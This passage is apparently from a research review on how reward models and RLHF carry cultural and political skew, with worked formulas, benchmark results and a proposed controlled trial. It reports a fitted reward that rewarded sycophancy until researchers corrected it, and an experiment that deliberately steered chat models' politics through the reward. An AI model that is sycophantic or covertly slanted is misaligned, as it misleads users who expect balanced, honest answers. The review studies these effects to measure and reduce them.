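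Comparing models within a row is safer than comparing rows, because each culture has its own questions and the German ones may be easier. The trained reward models beat the chat models by 6.5 points on the English questions but did about as well or worse in every other language. This suggests that trained reward models are relatively better in English, though only three were tested and two are versions of the same Skywork model. The English lead also comes partly from the idiom questions, where the chat models had trouble choosing among several good answers.

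A reward model can also prefer the right answer for the wrong reason. In an invented example, an answer about Chinese weddings tells guests to put money in a white envelope, the colour for funerals, instead of a red one. A good reward model should give this answer a much lower score than the correct one, but the score should hardly change if someone rephrases the correct answer or deletes the word "Chinese". Zhang, Chen and colleagues made both kinds of change to answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. The best models reacted mainly to changes in substance. The weaker ones, including four of the five trained reward models in this test, reacted more to the wording, the language or the cultural label.

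### The language of the answer

A reward model can score the same answer differently in another language. To measure this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept each prompt in its original language, translated the answer into ten languages and compared the scores. None of the trained reward models was fully consistent. The best one was fairly stable with Chinese prompts, while two others favoured answers in English.

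This kind of inconsistency can affect training because the answers are alternative responses to the same prompt. If an English answer to a Korean question scores 0.5 higher than its exact translation into Korean, training rewards the chat model more for answering in English.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested four trained reward models and four chat models on matching prompts and answers in 22 languages. Scores were biased upwards in languages with less available text, the opposite of a simple preference for English. But a difference in score level is mostly harmless in policy training when the prompt changes language along with the answer, because the scores then belong to different prompts.

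### Training a judge to write its criteria first

To make reward models rely less on surface features, Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose a method called Think-as-Locals. A language model reads the prompt and two answers, writes down criteria suited to the culture, and only then chooses. Reinforcement learning rewards it in two ways. It gets +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, and a second reward for useful criteria:

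criteria reward = log P(right choice, given the criteria) − log P(right choice without them)

If the criteria raise the model's probability of making the right choice from 50 to 80 percent, the second reward is ln(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.47. Criteria that lower that probability get a negative reward.

On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, the new method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62.6 to 78.8 percent, and of a 32-billion-parameter version from 71.4 to 84.3 percent. Much of the gain may come from the training data. When the researchers retrained an existing judge of the smaller size under comparable conditions, its score rose from 54.6 to 75.5 percent, which leaves about 3 points for the new method. Results in these three languages also can't show whether the method helps with cultures missing from the training data.

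*CRISP* (2026) trains reward models on norms that the prompt leaves unstated, and tests them by having each choose the best of up to 16 answers. Its reward models kept their advantage whichever language model had written the answers. However, an AI judge that had been told the relevant norm scored the chosen answers, so the result depends on who wrote the list of norms.

### What local readers notice and AI judges miss

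*JuICE* (2026) provides more recent evidence on AI judges. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice written by language models. Two AI judges also marked errors, and the final set of 7,470 contains only errors that human reviewers confirmed.

A fact check would miss many of these errors. One story set in Bangladesh puts its character in a coffee shop rather than the roadside tea stall a local reader would expect. Another describes the scent of jasmine as a pleasant part of an Indonesian city, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

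The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55 percent of the confirmed errors, and 46 percent of the passages it flagged matched one. GPT-5.5 did almost as well. No judge found more than 48 percent of the errors that people had spotted themselves. The six best judges were worst at noticing when an answer left out essential cultural context, catching 19 to 31 percent of these cases. Defining the types of error and giving examples helped one open model only slightly.

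The researchers warn against using the results to rank countries, because the errors differed in type and in how hard they were to find. The American answers had fewer obvious language mistakes, so a larger share of their errors were subtle. Finding every error is also harder than choosing the better of two answers, so an AI annotator that misses half the errors could still label most preference pairs correctly. It would be least reliable when both answers are factually correct but only one would sound natural to someone who lives in the country concerned.

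## Whether the skew reaches the finished chat model

In theory, a small skew in the reward is enough to make a chat model take one side almost every time. In practice, training can stop well before that point, and sometimes the skew doesn't seem to reach the chat model at all. For example, the model trained against Starling's reward did not adopt that reward's ranking of countries. But when Gaebler and colleagues deliberately changed how a reward scored political arguments, three chat models moved in the chosen direction, even on topics the training didn't cover.

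### From a reward gap to the policy's odds

Suppose a starting model has only two answers to a prompt, A and B, and the reward model scores A higher. Each time training shifts a little probability from B to A, the expected reward rises in proportion to the reward gap. The penalty for leaving the starting model rises too, slowly at first and then faster. The objective peaks where a further shift would add as much penalty as reward:

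reward gap = β × ln(new odds of A / old odds of A)

The odds of A are its probability divided by B's. Solving for the new odds gives

new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(reward gap / β)

With more than two answers, the same rule holds for every pair. Rafailov and colleagues give the general solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score / β).

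In the earlier example of an 80/20 sample of annotators, the A-leaning answer won 60 percent of comparisons, and the reward gap was about 0.405. If β is 0.1, the odds of the A-leaning answer grow by a factor of exp(gap/β), or about 58. A policy that started out giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the A-leaning one 58 times as often as the other. This shift raises the expected reward by 0.20 and the penalty by only 0.06.

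| β | Odds multiplied by | A's share if it starts at 50% | A's share if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 86% |

The odds grow exponentially with the reward gap. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by about 485 million. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who rescales the reward also changes the odds between political answers.

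### Preference collapse

With β at 1 and even starting odds, the policy gives the A-leaning answer 60 percent of the time, which is also how often annotators chose it. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) treat this match as the goal and show that training easily misses it. When β is 0.1, an answer that 70 percent of people prefer ends up with more than 99 percent of the probability. With no penalty, the policy gives only the majority's answer, even if the split is 51 to 49.

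In extreme cases, called "preference collapse," the policy's outputs barely reflect what the minority prefers. This can happen even when the reward model predicts everyone's choices perfectly, because the training objective turns a modest majority into near-unanimity.

The starting model can also cause a collapse. Suppose annotators prefer A by 60 to 40, but the starting model gives A only 1 percent of the time. With β at 1, the trained policy gives A about 1.5 percent of the time, so the annotators' preference has little effect. Xiao and colleagues checked for such imbalances by sampling two answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and from OPT 1.3B. The starting models often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' predictions were much less extreme.

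The researchers suspect that differences in length explain much of that result, because each additional word makes a particular text less probable. This makes the result weaker evidence about opinions, since a long answer and a short one can defend the same policy. Testing whether a starting model favors one side on rent control would require adding up the probabilities of all its answers on each side.

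Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the policy gives answers in the proportions the reward model predicts people prefer them. The term produced unnatural text on its own, so they applied it only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. The mismatch between policy and reward model then fell by 29 percent for Llama 2 and 41 percent for OPT. The method would prevent a modest skew from growing, but skew from an uneven sample of annotators would still reach the policy.

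### Why training stops short

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers often stop earlier to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues say that OpenAI appears to use early stopping. Stopping early limits the damage, though the policy is still moving towards the same skewed optimum. Training is also slow to strengthen rare answers, because the policy learns only from the answers it samples. An answer that starts with a probability of 1 percent appears about once in 100 samples.

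Other parts of the reward can hide a political skew. Suppose the policy starts with three equally likely answers, and the reward model scores the B-leaning answer 0, the A-leaning answer 0.405 and a balanced answer 1.0. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives the balanced answer 99.7 percent of the time. The A-leaning answer is still 58 times as likely as the B-leaning one, but users would almost never see either. The skew would reappear if something, such as an instruction to answer in a single sentence, ruled out the balanced answer.

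The formula applies to each prompt separately, and training can directly approach the optimum only on the prompts it includes. On other prompts, the policy's behaviour depends on how the network generalises from the training prompts, which the formula doesn't cover.

### Starling's ranking did not carry over

Ryan and colleagues could check whether country skew reaches the finished chat model because Starling's developers released both the reward model and the chat model trained with it, Starling LM. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B on example answers produced OpenChat 3.5, and reinforcement learning with the Starling reward model then turned that into Starling LM.

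The researchers reused their 554 questions about countries and the answer templates. For each of nine language models, they ranked the countries by the probability the model assigned to the completed answers. If Starling LM had absorbed the reward model's preferences, its ranking should have been similar to the reward model's.

They correlated poorly. The language models' rankings instead grouped by base model. Llama 2 and the three models built from it largely agreed with one another, as did Mistral and the four built from it, including Starling LM. Post-training had changed the rankings only slightly, whatever method the developers used.

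Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. If preference training doesn't include questions asking for opinions about countries, the reward never affects the answers to them, and the policy keeps its base model's preferences. The explanation is plausible, but they worked only with released models and didn't test it by training a second version of Starling LM with such questions included. A strong penalty or a short training run could also have left the rankings unchanged.

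The published comparison may also have missed a smaller effect. The probability a model assigns to a sentence about Canada or Comoros depends partly on how often the country's name appears in text. Models with the same base would share that pattern, which could hide a modest change in preference. By the formula, the reward should show up in the change from OpenChat to Starling LM, but the comparison uses each model's complete ranking. The null result therefore rules out a full transfer of the reward model's ranking, but not a slight shift towards it.

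### Changing a reward's politics on purpose

Gaebler and colleagues built a reward whose political content a developer can read and adjust. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, each with a definition and a scoring scale. About 60 percent of the criteria concern avoiding harm or being helpful. A single criterion for political balance proved too coarse, so they replaced it with two, one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for how fully it develops right-leaning arguments. The two scores distinguish an answer that argues both sides well from one that argues neither.

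The experiments used 89 of the criteria, mainly those on which answers differed enough to be informative. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each graded answers on every criterion, then ranked the same answers with the full constitution in the prompt. A version of the Bradley-Terry model for rankings gave each criterion a weight. An answer's reward is the weighted sum of its scores.

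To change the political lean, the researchers left the other weights alone and added one term:

new reward = old reward + (s / 2) × σ × (right-leaning score − left-leaning score)

Here the researchers choose s, and σ is the standard deviation of the old reward across political answers. Suppose σ is 1. A left-leaning answer has an old reward of 1.4 and scores 3 for left-leaning arguments and 1 for right-leaning ones. A right-leaning answer has an old reward of 1.0 and scores 1 for left-leaning arguments and 3 for right-leaning ones. At s = 0, the left-leaning answer has the higher reward. At s = 1, its reward drops to 0.4 and the right-leaning answer's rises to 2.0.

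The researchers generated 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics and held out seven of the topics, including abortion, guns and climate. For each of 1,000 questions on the other 18, they selected the candidate answer with the highest adjusted reward, and they fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated on a scale from −3 to +3 whether liberal or conservative Americans would like the fine-tuned model's answers better.

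As s increased, all three models gave more conservative answers, including on the seven topics they hadn't trained on. Their answers varied across settings about as much as answers to the same questions varied among existing open and commercial models. Gemma and Qwen reached or went beyond both ends of the existing models' range. The three models' general knowledge and willingness to help with harmful requests stayed fairly stable.

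Together with the Starling result, this suggests that the training has to include some political prompts, but not on every subject. A skew that training reinforces on taxes and immigration could spread to abortion. The comparison is loose, because one study measured the probability of fixed sentences about countries and the other judged freely written answers on American politics.

The candidate answers made the task easier than ordinary training would, because the researchers had instructed the models to argue strongly for one side and only briefly for the other, which produced answers with clearly different politics. Zhang and colleagues found that one-sided labels barely changed a model when the answers came from ordinary sampling. A skewed reward may therefore have little effect unless the answers vary politically.

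The policies also never went through reinforcement learning. They were fine-tuned on the top-scoring answer, a form of rejection sampling in which a reward gap matters only if it changes which answer ranks first. Even a tiny gap can therefore decide every close comparison, but a large one changes nothing if the same answer would have ranked first without it. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers, so it could push the policy beyond the best answer in a fixed pool. It could also find answers that the reward model scores too highly. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how their reward would perform under reinforcement learning.

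### Biased labels and two kinds of reward model

The same study includes the experiment on gender-biased labels described earlier and a comparison of ordinary reward models with those that sum scores on written criteria.

Each task described a person and offered two jobs, one in an occupation where at least 90 percent of American workers are women and one where at most 10 percent are. The researchers collected 400 preference pairs, then reversed each label that went against the stereotype with a probability that ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The share of labels that matched the stereotype rose from 52 to 58 percent, depending on the model, with no labels reversed, to 100 percent when all such labels were reversed.

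Five public reward models, including three from the Skywork series, passed the bias on to the chat models after being fine-tuned on these labels. With the criteria-based reward, the recommendations hardly changed, even when every label matched the stereotype.

The difference comes from what each reward can represent. An ordinary reward model processes the whole text and can learn that "Jennifer" goes with one job and "Michael" with the other. One of the written criteria covers treating people differently by gender, but it doesn't record which gender benefits, so a weight on it can punish or reward unequal treatment in general but cannot favour the stereotype. The comparison was slightly uneven, though, because the ordinary reward models trained on all 400 job pairs, whereas the criteria-based reward used 200 of them alongside unaltered rankings from three other experiments, which would dilute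 the bias.

Political bias in the labels would probably get through more easily, because this reward has separate criteria for left-leaning and right-leaning arguments. The researchers also fitted a version that could not reward undesirable behaviour or penalise desirable behaviour, but they left the weights on the two political criteria unconstrained. A developer can, however, inspect the weights. When the researchers fitted the reward to Gemma's rankings, it gave a positive weight to sycophancy, which the constitution discourages, and they noticed and corrected this. A developer could similarly make the two political weights equal, but that wouldn't remove a skew in the grading itself, for instance if the grader tended to see left-leaning answers as more honest or more caring.

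### Political slant in deployed chat models

Studies of released chat models mostly find a slant to the left, though its size depends heavily on the question and the model's instructions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers.

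On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. xAI's had the second strongest, though the company promotes them as unbiased. Ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

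These measurements are of perceived slant, so an accurate answer can count as slanted if readers dislike the facts. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, and people also considered the neutral answers better and more trustworthy. If annotators also prefer neutral answers, ordinary preference labels could push a chat model towards balance, whatever their politics.

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of newer models. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT frequently presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides. The Post found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43 percent of the time and gave both sides the other 57 percent. Grok 4.3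 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but its answers still leaned left more often than right.

The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, which leaves little room to present a second side. Critics also objected to the questions. One question was whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and "yes" counted as the right-leaning answer although many Republicans would reject it.

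A rerun of the test measured how much each objection mattered. Removing only the word limit lowered GPT-5.5's share of purely left-leaning answers to 62 percent, and removing all the instructions lowered it to 34 percent. Limiting the test to questions where each side's answer has substantial support within its own party lowered it to 16 percent. Claude's share in the rerun was 38 percent with the original instructions and zero under the last condition.

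An answer can give both sides and still favor one. On those remaining questions, 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers still favored the left-leaning arguments at least somewhat, compared with about 30 percent of Claude's. Language models did most of this scoring, so their own leanings could have affected it.

This pattern resembles the three-answer example above. Training may strongly favour balanced answers and slightly favour one side, so a tight word limit would expose the smaller preference. The forced answers would then show a real tendency but exaggerate what most users encounter. However, a preference left over from the base model would produce the same pattern.

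### Why the slant doesn't point to the reward model

Conservative chatbots help test the idea that liberal annotators cause the slant. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles". In the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs. If xAI used their outputs, Grok could have inherited a skew from another company's reward model rather than from xAI's own annotators.

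Instructions can also change the slant without changing the trained network, as the requests for neutrality did. Companies add hidden instructions to their chatbots, so a test of the public product measures the network and those instructions together. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed significantly as Washington's politics shifted. Either new instructions or new training could have caused that change.

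Geographic differences in chat models can mislead in the same way. Ryan and colleagues had language models guess the secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player hints at it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Mistral's base model got about 8 percent right for each group.

Fine-tuning on example answers, which produced OpenChat, raised accuracy by 36 points for American English, 28 for Nigerian English and 20 for Indian English. Reinforcement learning with the Starling reward then made no significant difference. Someone who compared only the base model with Starling LM would have found a wide new gap between the dialects and might well have blamed the reward model, even though nearly all of the gap existed before the reward was used.

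## What measurement would show that the data caused the skew

To find the cause of a reward model's skew, researchers would have to change the training labels while keeping everything else the same. An audit of the finished model can show that a skew exists, but not where it came from. For example, Starling's ranking of countries could come from GPT-4's labels or from the language model it was fine-tuned from, and scoring more countries wouldn't settle which.

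Existing experiments cover parts of this measurement. Christian and colleagues trained two base models on the same preference data, but they didn't vary the annotators. Oh and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of people in seven countries, but PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the topics differed between countries along with the labels.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came closest. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a shared pool of 1,761 answers to prompts about gender, and used these ratings to train the separate liberal and conservative models described earlier. But each answer had only about three raters, so the two groups' ratings only partly covered the same answers. The study also didn't use a reward model or measure political position.

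### Changing only the labels

A controlled trial would start with a fixed set of preference pairs, many of them about politics or particular countries. The two answers in each pair should take different positions, because one-sided labels barely changed a model when the answers were alike.

Two groups of annotators, such as Democrats and Republicans or people in the United States and Nigeria, then label every pair. Both groups see the same answers in the same language, follow the same instructions and give the same number of labels per pair. The researchers keep every label, because reducing them to a majority vote can change the result considerably. When Ali and colleagues trained models on all the ratings, toxicity fell by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 when they used the majority's rating.

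Some of the labels may already exist. Zhang and colleagues report that Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts with labels from at least ten people each. These prompts would be useful if enough of them have labels from both of the groups being compared. But even at three preference pairs per prompt, they would supply fewer than 8,000 pairs, while the smallest dataset in the experiments by Christian and colleagues had 13,000.

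Comparing the two groups' labels before training gives an estimate of how much the reward models should differ. If one group chooses the left-leaning answer in 60 percent of pairs and the other in 50 percent, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a reward gap of 0.41 for the first group and zero for the second. The trained models might differ by less than 0.41 if the base model's leanings persist, or by more if training amplifies small imbalances.

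To measure how large a difference could arise by chance, the researchers can also split one group of annotators at random and train a separate reward model on each half. Any difference between these two models is noise, and the difference between the models trained on the real groups has to be clearly larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test. It also includes cases where a real effect is known to exist and fixes in advance a threshold below which a difference counts as negligible.

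The researchers could check that the trial's test items can detect skew by training a reward model on labels that always favour the left. *PoliTune* (2024) reports that deliberately left-leaning or right-leaning preference data moved Llama 3 8B in the intended direction on a political quiz. If the test items couldn't detect the effect of such one-sided labels, a null result for the real annotators would be weak evidence that their labels cause no skew.

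Researchers can't randomly assign people to a country or a party, so one weakness would remain. American and Nigerian annotators might also differ in age, education or familiarity with chatbots. Matching the groups on such traits helps, but the result would still apply only to these particular annotators' labels, which might differ for reasons other than nationality.

### Changing only the reference reports

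To test how sources influence annotators, the researchers would keep the same annotators and change what they read. Suppose the pairs are about elections. One folder contains reports by institutions in North America and Europe, and the other contains reports on the same elections by institutions in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Each annotator uses one folder for half of the pairs and the other folder for the rest. A coin flip decides which half goes with which folder, so this part of the trial is a randomized experiment.

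The folders should cover the same events in similar detail. Otherwise, a difference in the labels could come from the amount of information in the reports rather than their assessments of the elections. Annotators should not search the web, and the researchers should record which reports each annotator opens, because a null result would be uninformative if nobody had read them. A third set of labels, from annotators given no reports, would show whether the reports affect the labels at all.

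### An example with two base models

The researchers then train reward models on each set of labels, using at least two base models. The numbers in this invented example are average reward gaps in favour of left-leaning answers.

| | Labels from group A | Labels from group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Base model 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | |

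Switching from group B's labels to group A's raises the gap by 0.30 on both base models, so the data effect is 0.30. Switching from base model 1 to base model 2 raises it by 0.20 with either set of labels, so the base-model effect is 0.20. An audit of only the reward model in the bottom left cell would have shown a gap of 0.60, but not how much each cause contributed.

The data effect might differ between base models. If base model 2 had a gap of 0.60 with both sets of labels, the effect would be zero on that model and 0.30 on the other. A report should give both figures, because the average of 0.15 would describe neither model. Gaps also tend to be larger when a reward model's scores are more spread out, so the researchers should compare how often the left-leaning answer gets the higher score, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

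Even with group B's labels and base model 1, a gap of 0.10 remains. It could come from a political lean that both groups share, from the answers themselves, or from the base model. Training another reward model without any of the political pairs would help narrow down the cause, since any political gap it had couldn't come from labels on political answers.

### Why one training run isn't enough

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the pairs. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from Gemma 2B on the same data with the same settings. The ten gave widely different scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Part of that variation may be harmless, since only the gaps between rewards affect training.

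But rankings can also vary by chance. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models built on language models pretrained with different seeds. Given 16 answers to choose from, two such reward models picked different winners more than half the time. A base-model effect in the trial could therefore come from chance rather than from differences in the web text.

Suppose the gap in the example varies across seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.15. With one run in each of the four cells, the estimated data effect of 0.30 is only twice its standard error of 0.15. The researchers also couldn't calculate that standard error, because they can't measure variation between seeds from one run per cell. Five runs per cell, or 20 reward models in total, would reduce the standard error to about 0.07.

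Repeating the training on the same labels measures only training noise. Another 200 annotators from the same country might choose differently, so each run should preferably use a new random sample of the group's annotators.

### Designing the test items

A test item needs two answers that differ only in the country or the political side. For countries, the difference can be a single word in a fixed template. Political positions are harder to isolate because changing the side usually means rewriting the sentence, and the new version may also be longer, less confident or less accurate.

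Differences in structure and length can easily affect a reward model's score more than politics does. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the models they tested preferred a structured answer 89.5 percent of the time and a wordier one 60.1 percent of the time. Ghate and colleagues wrote every position in every style, which prevents style from favouring one side. Accuracy needs a separate check by people who know the subject, which the TwinViews statements didn't have.

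Having a language model do the rewriting can introduce a different error, because the model may change more than it was asked to. *RATE* (2024) gives the example of an answer that started with a vowel, contained typing errors and scored −7.6. A model rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When the model rewrote the corrected answer to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, which suggests that the typing errors, not the vowel, had lowered the original score.

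For a fair comparison on a political item, a model would rewrite a left-leaning answer to lean right, then rewrite the result to lean left again, and the researchers would compare the two rewrites. *RATE* also suggests that much of the apparent preference for long answers may come from skipping the second rewrite.

Each question should also have a reversed version, as in Bladon and Bent's country test, to guard against a preference for particular words or positions. Their main analysis kept only scenarios in which the preference flipped with the question in at least 70 percent of model-language combinations. With a threshold of 50 percent, 75 of the 79 scenarios passed and the direction of the results did not change.

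Tests in several languages need the whole prompt translated. Bladon and Bent varied the language of the scenario and the question separately. With both in English, Mistral's chat model disfavoured China by 3.02 on their log-odds scale. Translating only the question into Chinese reduced this to 1.09, and translating only the scenario reduced it to 0.03. A test that translated just the question would have missed much of the effect. They used Claude to translate and acknowledge that the way a language model translates could affect the comparison, so professional translators would be better.

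Finally, the test should include nonsense pairs, such as two holiday recommendations that differ only in whether they name Melvoni or Drethia, two invented countries from Bladon and Bent's study. A reward model may still score one higher because of the name's sound or spelling. The typical gap between the scores in these pairs shows how far a meaningless change of wording can move a score. If relabelling by a different group changed the nonsense gaps as much as the political ones, the effect wouldn't be political.

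### How many items and how many models

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for how many items a comparison needs. Both reward models should score each item, so that the analysis can use the difference between their gaps on that item. If the two models' gaps have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing, because it adds precision without requiring more data.

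A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so the terms for random variation in answers drop out of Miller's formula. It then becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across items. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80 percent power. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 7.84 / 0.04, or about 196 items. In the earlier example, the data effect of 0.30 would be this size if the differences had a standard deviation of 1.5. An effect half as large would need four times as many items, about 784.

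The items have to be independent. Translating 196 items into ten languages produces 1,960 texts, but a reward model that treats an item oddly in English may well do the same in French. Miller found that allowing for related items raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88 on a set of mathematics questions repeated in several languages, and by a factor of 3.05 on a reading test with many questions about each passage. A calculation that treats every translation or paraphrase as a new item will therefore understate the uncertainty.

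Trained models and the annotators behind them are scarcer than test items, since writing a few hundred good items is feasible and scoring them takes little computing. With 10,000 items and one reward model per annotator group, researchers could establish very precisely that the two models differ. But two models trained on the same labels with different seeds would probably differ too, and more items can't show whether the labels caused the difference. Similarly, researchers can learn little about base models in general by comparing only two.

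### Separating slant from accuracy

A group's labels could make a reward model less accurate without making it politically skewed. One way to tell the difference is to test the model on questions with known answers and check whether its mistakes mostly favor one political side.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, did this with 20 chat models. They started from 10,490 findings in economics and finance journals, each about whether one thing raises or lowers another. For 1,056 of these findings, supporters of government intervention and of free markets would expect different results. For example, supporters of intervention might expect a minimum wage increase to sustain employment, while supporters of free markets might expect it to reduce hiring. The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of these cases, the interventionist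 side's in 507 and the market side's in 371.

On average, the models were right on 70.3 percent of the interventionist findings and 59.8 percent of the market findings. Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the interventionist findings. The exceptions included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which did slightly better on the market ones. The gap was 20 points in healthcare but only 1 point in trade. To check whether the market findings were harder, Lee and colleagues matched the two sets by subject and difficulty, which reduced the overall gap only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

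A gap in accuracy can arise without any slant, though. Suppose a model has no information about the individual studies but predicts the interventionist result 57.7 percent of the time, matching how often that result is correct in this collection. It would be right on 57.7 percent of the interventionist findings and 42.3 percent of the market ones, a gap of about 15 points. The real models predicted the interventionist result at a similar rate, 59.5 percent of the time.

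The direction of the errors is a better guide. Lee and colleagues measure it as

error lean = 100 × (interventionist errors − market errors) / all errors

The guessing model would make about 214 errors in each direction, so its error lean would be zero. The real commercial models averaged +2.3 and the open ones +7.3, with 15 of the 20 models above zero. This suggests a real lean towards intervention, but a much smaller one than the accuracy gap implies. After the matching, 18 models had a positive error lean. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the matched set has equal numbers on each side, so the guessing model would have a positive lean there too.

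The method also assumes that the published findings are right and that the labels correctly describe what each side expects. Language models assigned those labels, but two economics professors accepted more than 93 percent of the ones they reviewed.

In the trial, each reward model would score a correct and an incorrect answer to questions like these. Reward models built on the same base model start with the same estimates of which results are common. If the models trained on one group's labels made more mistakes, but equally in both directions, that group was probably less careful or less informed. If the mistakes shifted towards one side, the labels would have introduced a slant.

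### The instability of survey scores

Comparing reward models with national surveys, as Yang's measure does, would take less work than using matched items, but survey-style scores can change a great deal with the format of the test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading chat models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' average answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. A trivial change of format could therefore affect the scores more than the differences the test was supposed to measure.

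Similar instability appeared in a hiring task, where models compared cover letters written to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for an explanation before they gave a rating shifted their average preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to +1.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They had the model compare lives in 11 countries. A ranking appeared when it had to favour one country, but when they added the option of no preference, it chose that option every time.

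A reward model always scores one answer above another, even if the difference means nothing. Test sets should therefore include a third answer that treats both sides equally. If that answer scores far above the other two, the gap between those two will seldom affect what users see, unless a word limit or similar instruction rules out the balanced answer.

These problems affect the trial less than a single audit because it compares reward models on identical items, so any format effect they share equally cancels out. But researchers could still choose the items or countries that give the most interesting result. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the plan before running the test, as social scientists often do.

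### What counts as no skew

The trial measures the data's effect as a difference between reward models, so no one has to decide what a neutral score would be. That decision is needed to call any one model skewed, and the size and direction of the skew depend on it. Suppose a reward model's scores imply that 60 percent of people would choose an answer saying that grown children must support their parents. If neutral means equal scores for both answers, the model leans 10 points towards that view. If neutral means matching opinion in a country where 60 percent agree, it doesn't lean at all. If neutral means matching world opinion, and 75 percent of the world agrees, it leans 15 points the other way.

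Using equal scores as the baseline assumes that both answers deserve equal treatment and that the researchers chose the right two positions. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that full neutrality is unattainable and not always desirable, and that developers should aim for workable approximations.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes a standard of political neutrality called maximum equal approval. Suppose 70 percent of the left and 50 percent of the right approve of one answer, 62 percent of each side approve of a second, and 40 percent of each approve of a third. The method selects the second answer, because approval of the first is unequal and approval of the third is lower on both sides. This assumes that there are two sides and that their approval is the right test, so it could count against an accurate answer that one side dislikes.

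National opinion is a natural target for a chatbot that serves one country, but using it treats the majority's view as correct. A close match to national opinion can also be misleading. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models represented different countries, their answers clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. A country with middling values would appear well represented even if the model had learned nothing about it.

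Measuring world opinion, like reweighting the labels, requires choosing whether to count every person equally or every country equally. Language also complicates the comparison. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which covered 16 languages and 14 topics, found that the neutral point in models' answers shifts with the prompt's language. Its maps colour each country by its main language, so they can't show differences between countries with the same main language.

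Experts can also set the standard for neutrality. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) turned interviews with senior experts into editorial rules, with tests such as substituting or removing a word to see whether the verdict changes. It doesn't claim that these are the only or best definitions of neutrality. *NewsBench* (2026) also draws its standards from journalism, government and political institutions. It covers only left and right so far, but an extension to Western and non-Western perspectives is planned. Expert rules can take account of evidence and context, which a poll can't. But if most of the experts come from Western institutions, a reward model that shares their assumptions will look neutral, and the test will miss its skew.

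### Results that would count against the data

The simplest test of the data explanation is to compare the answers chosen by the two groups of annotators before training any reward models. If the groups chose almost the same answers, their labels couldn't account for much of a difference between the models.

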